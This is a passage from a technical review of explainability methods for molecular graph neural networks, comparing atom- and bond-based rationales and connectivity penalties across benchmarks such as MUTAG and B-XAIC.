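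An explanation with a high AUC can also give a poor picture when the known group is small. In Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the known groups are NO2 and NH2. *NICE* (2026), a paper on explaining trained networks, reports that these groups contain 3.78% of a molecule's bonds on average, or about two bonds in 50. If three other bonds ranked above those two, the AUC would still be 94, but a drawing of the top three bonds would miss the group.

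A more basic problem is that the network may not need every atom in the known group to predict the label. After one round of message passing, the nitrogen's vector already depends on both oxygens, so a network could detect a nitro group from that vector alone. An explanation that gave the nitrogen 1 and every other atom 0 would then be faithful, but its AUC would be only 67. In p-dinitrobenzene, either nitro group is enough to predict that one is present, and an explanation that highlighted only one would score 75. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) lists redundant rationales of this kind among the known faults of standard benchmarks, along with trivial solutions and weak predictors.

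An explanation can also score too high. One that highlights the nitro group scores 100 even if the network relied on the methyl carbon.

### GSAT: atom scores and a bond mask

DIR scores and removes bonds, while GREA scores atoms and divides up atom vectors. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) introduced GSAT, a model that always masks bonds but can compute the mask from scores on either bonds or atoms.

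In the version that scores bonds, a graph neural network first runs on the whole molecule and produces a vector for every atom. A small network takes the two vectors at the ends of a bond and outputs a probability p_uv. GSAT then draws a random value for each bond in every training pass:

$$\alpha_{uv} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{uv})$$

GSAT keeps the bond if α is 1 and removes it if α is 0. A strict yes-or-no draw would block the gradients needed for training, so GSAT uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax. The same graph neural network then runs again on the reduced molecule, and a classifier predicts the label from the network's output.

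This is re-encoding, so a removed bond carries no messages in the second run. But the mask applies only to the adjacency matrix, so an atom that has lost all its bonds keeps its features, and the formula does not remove it from the readout.

The training loss adds a penalty to the prediction error:

$$-\ln P(y \mid G_S) + \beta \sum_{(u,v)} D(p_{uv}), \qquad D(p) = p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

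G_S is the thinned molecule and r is a fixed rate. D is a KL divergence, which measures how far a bond's probability p is from r. With r = 0.5, the value used for MUTAG, D rises from zero when p = r to 0.69 when the model keeps the bond every time. Miao and colleagues set β to one divided by the number of bonds, which turns the sum into an average.

For 4-nitrotoluene, the penalty would be 0.14 for keeping the two N–O bonds every time and leaving the other eight at 0.5, and 0.69 for keeping all ten every time. Certainty about a bond is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Bonds that don't improve the prediction stay near r, where random removal makes them an unreliable source of information. The rationale consists of the bonds with the highest probabilities. Its size can differ from molecule to molecule, and GSAT has no term for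 size or connectedness.

Miao and colleagues prove that the subgraph that determines the label is the best solution to the objective GSAT approximates. The proof assumes that, apart from independent noise, the label is an invertible function of that subgraph, so the subgraph could be worked out from the label. This assumption fails for MUTAG, the dataset on which GSAT did best, because two different groups, NO2 and NH2, indicate the same label.

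An appendix describes the version that scores atoms. The small network gives each atom a probability p_v, GSAT draws a value α_v for each atom, and a bond's weight is the product of the two:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \alpha_u\, \alpha_v$$

Suppose the nitrogen and both oxygens each have a 0.9 probability of being kept, and C1 has 0.2. Each N–O bond is then kept in 81% of draws and the N–C1 bond in 18%. A draw that removes the nitrogen also removes all three of its bonds. With yes-or-no draws, the bonds that remain are exactly those between two kept atoms, as in a node-induced subgraph, so the rationale can still be in several pieces.

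Miao and colleagues found node scores "especially useful" for molecules and large graphs. They scored nodes in MUTAG, the OGB molecule datasets and MNIST-75sp, and edges in all their other datasets.

### The MUTAG results

The table gives each method's AUC for recovering the known rationale. GraphMask is another method that scores edges in the input graph of a trained network. BA-2Motifs is a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either a house or a five-node cycle. The figures for MUTAG include standard deviations over repeated runs.

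| Method | What it scores | MUTAG | BA-2Motifs | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.5 | Spurious-Motif, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | edges | 61.98 ± 5.45 | 67.35 | 62.62 | 58.86 |
| PGExplainer | edges | 60.91 ± 17.10 | 84.59 | 69.54 | 72.34 |
| GraphMask | edges | 62.23 ± 9.01 | 92.54 | 72.06 | 66.68 |
| DIR | edges | 64.44 ± 28.81 | 82.78 | 78.15 | 49.08 |
| IB-subgraph | nodes | 91.04 ± 6.59 | 86.06 | 57.29 | 47.29 |
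| GSAT | nodes on MUTAG, edges elsewhere | 99.60 ± 0.51 | 98.74 | 78.45 | 71.97 |

On MUTAG, the two methods that score atoms do far better than the four that score bonds. GSAT's AUC of 99.6 is strong even allowing for the small size of the groups. In a molecule with 50 bonds, it means that, on average, only about 0.2 bonds outside the group rank above each bond in the group. A drawing of the right number of top-ranked bonds would nearly always show the whole group.

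Results on the other datasets make it hard to attribute better explanations to selecting atoms. GSAT, which scores edges, reached an explanation AUC of 98.74 on BA-2Motifs. On Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5, IB-subgraph, which selects nodes, scored well below DIR, which selects edges.

DIR's scores on MUTAG had a mean of 64.44 and a standard deviation of 28.81. With that mean, the standard deviation could be at most about 24 if every run had scored between 50 and 100. At least one run therefore scored below 50, which means it ranked bonds outside the groups above those inside more often than not. DIR's rationale depended heavily on the random seed, so a drawing from a single run would be poor evidence about the method.

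The scores of the post-hoc methods depend on which trained network they explain. PGExplainer scored 87.3 on MUTAG in its original experiments, which used a selected network. Miao and colleagues trained a new network for each run and obtained 60.91. They also found that PGExplainer and GraphMask selected good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, then got substantially worse as their training loss continued to fall. They attribute this to overfitting, where the explainer finds features that happen to separate the training labels. The network itself might also have used such features, and results on MUTAG alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

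The choice of test molecules is another weakness. Miao and colleagues randomly split MUTAG into training (80%) and validation (20%) sets, then scored the explanations on the mutagens that contain NO2 or NH2. Those mutagens seem to come from the training and validation sets, so the scores probably don't measure performance on unfamiliar molecules. They also don't show what GSAT highlights in a mutagen with neither group, or in a non-mutagen with NO2.

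No table in the paper compares atom scores with bond scores with everything else fixed. The experiments that remove one component at a time use Spurious-Motif, where GSAT scores edges. At b = 0.9, removing the random draws lowered GSAT's AUC from 71.97 to 55.27, and using a more expressive network raised it to 88.66. Neither change switched from edges to nodes, so other factors can easily cause gaps of more than 15 points. Researchers still build on GSAT, as Cai and colleagues did in 2026, but no later study found so far isolates the choice between atoms and bonds. Running GSAT on MUTAG with each kind of score would directly test whether that choice matters.

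### B-XAIC: real molecules with labels set by rules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, generated labels from structural rules to avoid uncertain experimental labels. Their benchmark has 50,000 drug-like molecules from the ChEMBL database and seven yes-or-no tasks. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and halogens, respectively. The fourth is to detect indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen. The fifth is to detect any of 480 PAINS, patterns known to cause false positives in many laboratory screens. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

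A trained network could have learned a shortcut instead of the rule that determines the correct label. Proszewska and colleagues tested for this by changing the atoms of the known rationale to carbon and keeping the old labels. The table shows the effect on classification F1, which combines precision and recall, for GIN, their best network. They didn't run this test on the ring tasks.

| Task | Molecules with the pattern | Share of their atoms in the pattern | F1 | F1 after the change to carbon |
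|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2.2% | 4.1% | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Phosphorus | 13.2% | 4.3% | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| Halogen | 55.9% | 6.0% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Indole | 36.8% | 31.3% | 99.3 | 8.6 |
| PAINS | 32.9% | 34.1% | 94.0 | 39.6 |
| More than four rings | 30.1% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 5.7% | 27.1% | – | – |

For the first four tasks, the network clearly depended on the right atoms. On PAINS, it still recognised many molecules after the change, perhaps partly because the pattern's existing carbons and ring skeleton stay in place.

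On large rings, the network's F1 is 93.0 with classes weighted by size, but always answering "no" would score about 91.6 because so few molecules have a large ring. With both classes weighted equally, the network's F1 is only 70.0. If an explanation on this task is poor, the reason may be that the network never learned the rule properly.

For molecules that contain the pattern, B-XAIC scores explanations by AUC over atoms or bonds. For molecules without it, no atom should stand out, so the benchmark checks for outliers. If the middle half of a molecule's atom scores lies between 0.10 and 0.20, the test allows one and a half times that width on either side, from −0.05 to 0.35. A single atom with a score of 0.40 makes the explanation fail. Giving every atom the same score always passes this test but gives an AUC of only 50, so a good method has to do well on both.

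Few of the 16 explainers recovered the known functional groups. Guided Backprop, which traces the prediction back through the network to the input features, had the best average AUC for atoms (87) but passed the outlier test on only 41% of molecules without the pattern. PGMExplainer, which models how the prediction depends on each atom, had an AUC of 76 and passed on 98% of these molecules. GNNExplainer had an AUC of 67 and passed on 68%. The explainers performed best on single atoms and worst on rings.

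For bonds, PGExplainer had the highest AUC (72) but passed the outlier test on 2% of molecules. It nearly always highlighted something, whether or not the pattern was there. DIR has a similar limitation because it puts a fixed share of each molecule's bonds into the rationale.

### Atoms and bonds on the same molecules

These averages can't settle whether atoms or bonds are easier to score correctly. The averages for atoms cover all seven tasks, while those for bonds leave out the three single-atom tasks, which are the easiest. But Proszewska and colleagues also give separate results for both atoms and bonds on PAINS and large rings, limited to molecules that the network classified correctly. Nine explainers score both. Their averages are:

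| | PAINS: atoms | PAINS: bonds | Large rings: atoms | Large rings: bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC when the pattern is present | 69 | 66 | 67 | 60 |
| Passed the outlier test when it is absent | 48% | 31% | 58% | 33% |

On PAINS, six of the nine explainers had a higher AUC for atoms, but the average lead was only three points. On large rings, all nine did better with atoms. The gap was wider when the pattern was absent, with eight of the nine explainers doing better with atoms on PAINS and all nine on large rings.

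This is the closest available comparison of the two approaches, because the molecules and the network are the same. It favours atoms, but by a much smaller margin than on MUTAG. Part of the difference in the outlier test may come from how the software stores the graph. If each bond appears as two directed edges, a molecule has about twice as many bond scores as atom scores, and one outlier among them is enough to fail the test.

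The comparison also covers only explainers applied to a trained network, so it leaves out DIR, GREA and GSAT, which learn their scores along with the prediction. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) used the benchmark for a model that scores whole fragments. B-XAIC scores explanations against its rules and doesn't include chemists' ratings of atom and bond explanations for the same molecules, which would also be useful.

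Even a perfect explainer might not score 100 on B-XAIC. For small molecules, Proszewska and colleagues ran the trained network on every subset of atoms and calculated exact Shapley values. An atom's Shapley value is the average change in the network's output when that atom is added, across every order of adding the atoms. The AUC of these values was 100 for the three single-atom tasks and 98 for indole, but only 77 for PAINS and 76 for large rings. In one PAINS molecule it was 10, so nearly all the atoms outside the pattern contributed more to the network's output than those inside it. An explainer that scores 70 on PAINS may therefore describe the network better than its score suggests.

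### Networks with a rule set by hand

One way to remove this doubt is to build the network by hand. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 message-passing networks so that each detects one ring-free chemical pattern. They tested each network on more than five million molecules that lack its pattern, and on molecules that contain it, and found no errors. If an explainer highlights the wrong atoms in one of these networks, the cause can't be a shortcut the network learned.

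GNNExplainer and PGExplainer mostly did no better than chance. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each atom as the atom's features grow from zero to their real values, did much better. With one of the two readouts that Matuszek and colleagues tried, it ranked the atoms perfectly for most patterns.

PGExplainer failed partly because it scores a bond from the final vectors of its two atoms. In these networks, many of those vectors are zero by the last round, both inside and outside the pattern, so it can't distinguish relevant bonds from irrelevant ones. DIR's dot product and GREA's scoring network would have the same problem with such vectors. But both models train the network that produces the vectors, so it can learn to keep the information they need.

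WOMBAT evaluates only atoms, but PGExplainer scores only bonds, so Matuszek and colleagues gave each atom the sum of its bonds' scores. This favours atoms with many bonds. If all ten bonds in 4-nitrotoluene had the same positive score, the AUC would be 50 for the nitro group's bonds but 33 for its atoms after the conversion, because each oxygen has only one bond. Comparing the two approaches fairly would require known rationales for both atoms and bonds, as in B-XAIC.

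Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that detect the same pattern and make identical predictions on real molecules. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for one network. The other network performed redundant calculations on neighbouring atoms, and its attributions spread to atoms outside the pattern.

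## How can a rationale be made connected, and when should it not be?

Nothing in the training of DIR or GREA rewards a rationale for staying in one piece. Models that select words from a text had such a reward six years before GREA. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one network to select words from beer reviews and another to predict the reviewers' ratings from those words alone. They wanted phrases such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" instead of isolated words, so they added two penalties to the prediction error:

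$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here z_t is 1 if the model selects word t and 0 otherwise. The first sum counts the selected words, and the second counts the places where a selection starts or stops. In the middle of a review, a six-word phrase has two such breaks, while six isolated words have twelve.

With these penalties, 96% of the words selected for a beer's appearance came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model. These figures measure relevance rather than coherence, but they suggest that favouring phrases did not stop the model from selecting relevant words. Later text models kept both penalties. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a version in which the first penalty pulls the share of selected words towards a preset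 level. GREA's size penalty does the same for atoms, but GREA has no counterpart to the second penalty.

### From breaks in a text to cut bonds

The obvious counterpart for a molecule adds up the differences between the scores of bonded atoms:

$$\sum_{(u,v) \in E} |m_u - m_v|$$

With a hard mask, this sum is the number of cut bonds, meaning bonds with one atom in the rationale and the other in the environment. In 4-nitrotoluene, selecting the nitro group cuts one bond (N–C1), while selecting the scattered atoms Oa, Ob and C7 cuts three.

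However, the number of cut bonds doesn't reliably indicate the number of pieces. The atoms N, C1 and C2 form one piece but have four cut bonds (N–Oa, N–Ob, C1–C6 and C2–C3), so this penalty would be lower for the three isolated atoms. Unlike a phrase in a text, which always has two ends, a piece of a molecule can have any number of bonds leading out of it. The penalty is also zero whenever all atoms have the same score, so a soft mask can avoid it without selecting any particular atoms.

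### The connectivity loss

*Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses a different penalty in IB-subgraph, the atom-selecting method that did well on MUTAG. IB-subgraph computes the rationale's vector much as GREA does. It is trained to find a rationale that is informative about the label but reveals little else about the molecule. A separate network estimates how much the rationale reveals, and training that network in an inner loop makes the method slow. Miao and colleagues needed about 150 hours to train IB-subgraph for 100 epochs on the HIV molecules, compared with 15 minutes for GSAT.

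The connectivity loss uses a matrix S with one row per atom, which contains the atom's probabilities of belonging to the rationale and to the environment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \big\lVert \text{Norm}(S^\top A S) - I \big\rVert_F$$

A is the adjacency matrix, Norm divides each row by its sum, I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With a hard assignment, the diagonal entries of SᵀAS are twice the number of bonds inside the rationale and twice the number inside the environment, and both off-diagonal entries are the number of cut bonds.

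For the nitro group of 4-nitrotoluene, two bonds are inside the rationale, seven are inside the environment and one is cut:

$$S^\top A S = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 14 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.20 \\ 0.07 & 0.93 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{con} = 0.30$$

For the scattered atoms Oa, Ob and C7, no bond is inside the rationale:

$$S^\top A S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 3 & 14 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.18 & 0.82 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{con} = 1.44$$

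The next table adds three more cases.

| Molecule | Rationale | Pieces | Cut bonds | Connectivity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Nitrotoluene | N, Oa, Ob | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 4-Nitrotoluene | C1, C2, C3, C4 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4-Nitrotoluene | Oa, Ob, C7 | 3 | 3 | 1.44 |
| 4-Nitrotoluene | every atom at 0.5 | – | – | 1.00 |
| p-Dinitrobenzene | both nitro groups | 2 | 2 | 0.35 |

The uniform mask now has a high loss, which was one of Yu and colleagues' aims. They found that a poor start to training could leave every atom's two probabilities nearly equal. The last row shows that the loss does not measure how many pieces the rationale has. Two complete nitro groups on opposite sides of a ring have a much lower loss than a connected arc of ring carbons, because the groups have few cut bonds for their size.

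In 4-nitrotoluene, separating the nitro group from the rest of the molecule gives the lowest connectivity loss of any hard split, regardless of the labels. The loss is the same whichever side is the rationale, so the choice between them depends on the prediction error. The known groups in MUTAG are also attached to the rest of the molecule by one bond, so IB-subgraph's high explanation AUC on that dataset may be partly due to this loss, as well as to scoring atoms.

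The connectivity loss favours rationales that cover about half of a large molecule. In a molecule with 50 bonds, for example, separating a nitro group gives a loss of 0.28, but cutting a single bond near the middle gives about 0.04. IB-subgraph relies on its information penalty to keep rationales smaller.

### Counting the pieces

Yu and colleagues also counted the pieces in each rationale, which Liu and colleagues did not do for GREA or DIR. They used molecules from the ZINC database and four computed properties: drug-likeness, activity against a dopamine receptor, and stability in human and in mouse liver preparations. Their baseline was a GCN that gives each atom an attention weight and selects those with the highest weights. The table shows the average number of pieces per molecule.

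| Method | Drug-likeness | Dopamine receptor | Human liver | Mouse liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, top 50% of atoms | 3.38 | 1.94 | 3.11 | 5.16 |
| Attention, top 70% of atoms | 2.04 | 1.76 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| IB-subgraph | 1.57 | 1.08 | 2.29 | 2.06 |

The attention baseline's result is direct evidence that selecting atoms doesn't by itself produce a connected rationale. The baseline scores atoms and uses vectors that already include context, the two features that Liu and colleagues credited for GREA's coherence. Its rationales were still in two to five pieces when it selected half the atoms.

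Those features may help somewhat. In a molecule with 23 atoms and 25 bonds, half the atoms chosen at random would form about 5.5 pieces on average. If the ZINC molecules are of similar size, the attention weights did better than chance on three properties, but only barely better on stability in mouse liver.

IB-subgraph's rationales had the fewest pieces on all four properties, though still more than two on both liver tasks. Their size was not fixed, and larger selections tend to have fewer pieces, as the two attention rows show, so some of the advantage could come from selecting more atoms. The table also has no row for IB-subgraph without the connectivity loss.

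Yu and colleagues did remove the loss in a different test, which measured how far the rationale's property differed from the whole molecule's. Without the loss, the average difference rose from 0.06 to 0.15 for dopamine-receptor activity and from 0.72 to 1.58 for stability in mouse liver. Training also became unstable. But they scored only the largest piece of each rationale, so the test penalised scattered rationales even if the discarded pieces mattered.

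### Growing a connected set of bonds

Selecting bonds can guarantee a connected rationale if the selection rule requires it. Like DIR, the model in *L2XGNN* scores bonds by a dot product, but it builds the rationale outward from the highest-scoring bond. It repeatedly adds the highest-scoring bond that touches one already selected, until it has k bonds.

On the invented scores for 4-nitrotoluene used earlier, DIR's ranking with k = 4 gave three separate pieces: C2–C3, C5–C6 and the complete nitro group. With the same scores and k, the connected rule starts at C2–C3, then adds C1–C2, C1–C6 and C5–C6. This gives a connected arc of five ring carbons but leaves out the nitro group. As k increases, the rule completes the ring before it reaches the nitrogen, and it includes the whole nitro group only when k = 9.

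The rule fails partly because it never reconsiders its first choice. With k = 2, it selects C2–C3 and C1–C2, whose dot products add up to 2.85, although the two N–O bonds are also connected and add up to 4.00. Searching for the connected set with the highest total would avoid this error, but at k = 4 that search would still select the ring arc.

L2XGNN applies the rule throughout training, so training can change the scores. It first selects a connected subgraph using slightly randomised scores. It then shifts the scores in the direction that would reduce the prediction error and selects again. Bonds that appear only in the second selection get higher scores, and bonds that appear only in the first get lower ones. If the nitro group were necessary for the prediction, this process could raise its bonds' scores above those of the ring's bonds.

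*L2XGNN* compares the connected rule with taking the k highest-scoring bonds. This isolates the effect of the connectivity constraint better than any comparison of GREA with DIR. F1, computed over five data splits, measures how well the selected bonds match the known rationale.

| Dataset | Known rationale | F1: connected | F1: unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG₀ (mutagenicity) | benzene ring with a nitro group | 70.7 ± 4.3 | 66.9 ± 3.5 |
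| BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | a house or a five-node cycle | 63.8 ± 1.0 | 67.1 ± 2.0 |

The constraint helped on molecules, but the 3.8-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between splits. The gain may also depend on what the known rationale includes. According to *L2XGNN*, the unconstrained version always highlighted the nitro group in the drawings but sometimes missed the carbon ring, while the connected version usually found both. If the known rationale had been only the nitro group, the extra ring bonds would have counted as errors.

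On BA-2Motifs, the connectivity constraint lowered F1 by 3.3 points even though every known rationale in that dataset is connected. A rule that grows a rationale outwards from one edge produces a connected subgraph, but it can start in the wrong place or spread into the base graph.

The effect on prediction was mixed too. *L2XGNN* reports that connected selection was more accurate on most datasets, but in its results for six datasets and three types of network, connected selection was more accurate in 9 of the 18 combinations, less accurate in 8 and tied in one. On MUTAG it was more accurate with all three networks, by 0.6 to 4.7 points, but the standard deviations there were around 8 or more.

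### Comparing the shape of the rationale with the rest

*TopInG* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses topology without requiring the rationale to be in one piece. The model, also called TopInG, scores the bonds and adds them to an empty graph from highest score to lowest. It records when separate parts join, when rings close, and how long each of these features lasts as more bonds are added. This kind of record is called persistent homology.

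With the invented bond scores, the nitro group's bonds enter at 0.88 and the benzene ring closes at 0.64. The two parts stay separate until the N–C1 bond enters at 0.61. A large gap between the score at which a part forms and the score at which it joins something else suggests that it is a distinct unit.

TopInG computes one record for the rationale and another for the rest of the graph, and its loss falls as the two become more different. A second term pushes the scores into two clusters, around 0.25 and 0.75, so that few bonds score near the cutoff. The proof that the correct rationale is the best solution assumes that the rationale has fewer bonds than the rest of the graph and that every part of it is needed to determine the label.

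In the TopInG experiments, Xin and colleagues scored atoms first, then gave each bond the lower or the higher of its two atoms' scores, so TopInG is not purely an edge-selecting method. Under the lower-score rule, a bond passes the cutoff only if both of its atoms do, which gives the same bonds as selecting atoms directly.

The table shows explanation AUC for models built on GIN. Benzene contains 12,000 molecules, and the task is to detect a benzene ring. The other two datasets are synthetic. In one, positive graphs contain both a house and a grid, and in the other they contain at least one of the two.

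| Method | MUTAG | Benzene | House and grid | House or grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 64.4 | 54.1 | 65.0 | 59.7 |
| GSAT | 99.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 83.6 |
| TopInG | 95.8 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 88.6 |

TopInG scored higher than GSAT on three of these datasets and lower on MUTAG. This would make sense if the topological term mainly helps find rings, because benzene rings, houses and grids all contain cycles, whereas nitro and amino groups do not. With a more powerful network that represents small rings explicitly, TopInG reached 100 on the last three datasets but only 96.4 on MUTAG.

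Removing the topological term from that stronger version lowered its AUC from 100 to 97.9 on BA-2Motifs and from 99.9 to 92.2 on a dataset of houses and grids. The term therefore improved the explanations, but these tests used synthetic graphs, and Xin and colleagues did not count how many separate pieces each explanation contained.

### Selecting whole fragments

A chemist would rarely ask whether only two of a nitro group's three atoms matter. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* introduced SEAL, which keeps explanations from splitting such groups by dividing each molecule into fragments before training. SEAL uses a modified version of BRICS, a set of rules for cutting molecules at chemically sensible bonds. The modified version separates side chains from rings and cuts any bond that joins two rings but is not part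 of a ring itself.

For 4-nitrotoluene, these rules give three fragments: the nitro group, the benzene ring and the methyl carbon. A model that selects atoms has 1,024 possible rationales, counting the empty one, but a model that selects fragments has eight, none of which splits the nitro group.

SEAL adds up the atom vectors in each fragment, and a small network turns the sum into a single number, the fragment's contribution. The prediction is the total of these contributions plus a constant:

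$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = \text{MLP}\Big(\sum_{v \in F_i} h_v\Big)$$

Message passing could still carry information from one fragment to another. SEAL uses separate weights for messages within and between fragments, and penalises the size of the between-fragment weights by a factor λ. This reduces the leakage but may not remove it.

The SEAL experiments used B-XAIC, the benchmark with labels set by structural rules, to compare SEAL with six explainers applied to a trained GIN. The last column covers molecules without the pattern and gives the share in which no atom's score stood out.

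| Task | AUC: SEAL | AUC: best other explainer | SEAL: no outliers when the pattern is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen | 100 | 100 | 32% |
| Phosphorus | 99 | 100 | 16% |
| Boron | 88 | 100 | 44% |
| Indole | 96 | 87 | 65% |
| PAINS | 83 | 81 | 68% |
| More than four rings | 98 | 69 | 71% |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 34 | 67 | 47% |

SEAL did best where the pattern matches whole fragments. Its lead was largest in detecting more than four rings, where the known rationale is spread across the molecule. The fragments it highlights can be far apart, so it could highlight all the rings without including the atoms between them.

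A fragment that is too large can hide which of its atoms matters, as happens with boron. The boron atom often belongs to a bigger group that the rules don't divide, and every atom in that group gets the same score. Suppose a molecule has 30 atoms, with its only boron in an eight-atom fragment that SEAL correctly ranks first. The boron then beats 22 atoms and ties with seven, for an AUC of 88. SEAL's average was also 88, and it stayed there at all eight tested values of λ, which controls how much information passes between fragments. We would expect this if the limit came from how the molecule is divided.

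The result for large rings, an AUC of 34, is worse and harder to explain. The SEAL paper attributes it to large fragments and the small number of positive examples. But if SEAL had ranked the fragment containing the ring first, the AUC could not have fallen below 50, however large the fragment was. SEAL therefore usually ranked other fragments higher, even though it separated positive from negative molecules almost perfectly.

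PAINS patterns can extend across several fragments, so restricting messages between fragments worsens both classification and explanation. SEAL's classification F1 rose from 0.86 with strong restriction (λ = 2) to 0.96 with none, and its explanation AUC rose from 77 to 83.

SEAL also highlights too much when there is nothing to find. On the phosphorus task, its explanations passed the outlier test in only 16% of the molecules without phosphorus. The fragments may contribute to this, because when one fragment contains more than three-quarters of a molecule's atoms, the middle half of the atom scores are identical and any fragment with a different score counts as an outlier.

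Chemists nevertheless preferred SEAL's explanations. For each of 19 compounds, study participants with at least a master's degree in chemistry chose the drawing that best showed which atoms increase solubility. Every drawing highlighted about half the atoms. SEAL's drawing received the most votes for 14 of the 19 compounds. The options included a drawing of randomly chosen fragments, which helps test whether people prefer whole groups regardless of which ones a model selects.

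### When the right answer has several pieces

Miao and colleagues deliberately left any connectivity constraint out of GSAT. They argue that a molecule's properties, such as solubility, can depend on several functional groups scattered across it. A hydroxyl or amino group makes a molecule more soluble wherever it is attached, while the groups that reduce solubility range from a single chlorine atom to large carbon structures. Requiring the rationale to be one connected piece, or a piece of a given size, would be wrong for many of these molecules.

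To test this, they built synthetic graphs with two or three house motifs and used the number of houses as the label. Both classes contain houses, so a rationale with just one house gives no information about the label. GSAT highlighted the separate houses accurately in the drawings, and GraphMask did less well, but there are no scores over the whole dataset. The house-and-grid results are stronger evidence, since positive graphs there need both motifs and GSAT reached an AUC of 92.9 without a connectivity constraint.

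These tasks are artificial, but the same problem arises in p-dinitrobenzene if the task is to predict whether a molecule has two nitro groups. Together the groups have six atoms and four bonds. Connecting them would take at least four ring carbons, so the rationale would contain at least ten of the molecule's twelve atoms. With a limit of four bonds, L2XGNN's rule could not include both groups.

A penalty is more forgiving than a strict rule because the prediction error can outweigh it. The penalties from text rationales, applied to p-dinitrobenzene, give these costs:

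| Rationale | Atoms | Cut bonds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nitro group | 3 | 1 | 3λ₁ + λ₂ |
| Both nitro groups | 6 | 2 | 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ |
| Both groups and four ring carbons between them | 10 | 2 | 10λ₁ + 2λ₂ |
| Whole molecule | 12 | 0 | 12λ₁ |

The two separate groups always have a lower total penalty than the connected version. A model would keep the second group if doing so reduced the prediction error by more than 3λ₁ + λ₂, which it should when the label depends on the number of groups. If one nitro group were enough to determine the label, the model could drop the other. But if λ₂ were more than three times λ₁, selecting the whole molecule would have a lower total penalty than selecting both groups. Too strong a penalty for breaks can therefore produce an explanation that doesn't single out any part of the molecule.

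Some properties depend on the atoms between two groups. For example, two nitro groups on a ring can be on neighbouring carbons, one carbon further apart or on opposite sides. If a classifier re-encodes only the two groups, it can't tell these three molecules apart. A connected rationale that includes the shortest path between the groups would distinguish them, so requiring connection would help even though the nitro groups are separate.

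A connectivity constraint is most useful when there is good reason to expect a single group, or when the arrangement of several groups matters. It forces an error when separate groups contribute independently or when the number of groups determines the label. If the groups are known in advance but their number is not, selecting whole fragments is safer, provided the fragments match the chemical groups.

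Oxygen permeability probably depends on several groups. For example, Liu and colleagues associated higher permeability with non-aromatic rings and methyl groups, which need not be adjacent. A good rationale for a polymer could therefore have several pieces, so the distance between DIR's selected bonds is not necessarily a fault. A stronger objection would be that the selection splits functional groups, and checking that requires counting whole and broken groups as well as pieces.

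## Does the highlighted subgraph contain what the model used?

GREA can highlight the right atoms while its prediction depends on others, because it computes its atom vectors on the whole molecule. With five rounds of message passing, even the methyl carbon of 4-nitrotoluene can influence the nitrogen's vector, so a rationale with only the nitro group can contain information about all of the molecule.

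### How outside information enters the rationale

One round with invented numbers shows the effect. N starts at 3, each oxygen at 2 and C1 at 1, and every atom adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. The mask is 1 for N, Oa and Ob and 0 for every other atom.

| | N | Oa | Ob | Rationale total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut molecule, C1 starts at 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Uncut molecule, C1 starts at 4 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
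| O–N–O re-encoded alone, either case | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 |

C1 has a score of 0, so its own vector adds nothing to the rationale. Changing its starting number still raises the total from 18 to 21, because the nitrogen has already added C1's number to its own. When the network re-encodes O–N–O alone, the nitrogen receives no message from C1, so the total is 17 with either starting number.

Atoms outside the rationale contribute a larger share of its total as the number of message-passing rounds grows. If every atom starts at 1 and each round is the same plain sum, atoms outside the nitro group supply 13% of the rationale's total after one round, 35% after three and 49% after five. The methyl carbon supplies only 0.3% after five rounds, but a trained network can amplify some signals and suppress others. The figures therefore illustrate how much outside information can reach the rationale and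 don't measure how much a real model uses. GREA's virtual node also shortens the path from outside atoms to the rationale.

Re-encoding the subgraph can also leak some information about the rest of the molecule. The usual atom features include the number of bonded neighbours and aromaticity, which software computes on the whole molecule. In an O–N–O subgraph, a neighbour count of 3 on the nitrogen shows that a bond is missing, and an isolated aromatic carbon implies a ring.

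### Does replacing the environment help?

Environment replacement does not remove this information, because GREA adds the borrowed environment vector after message passing has finished. If that environment contributes 10, the totals of 18 and 21 become 28 and 31. If it contributes 25, they become 43 and 46. The difference of 3 that came from C1 remains whichever environment is added, and the predictor can learn to use it.

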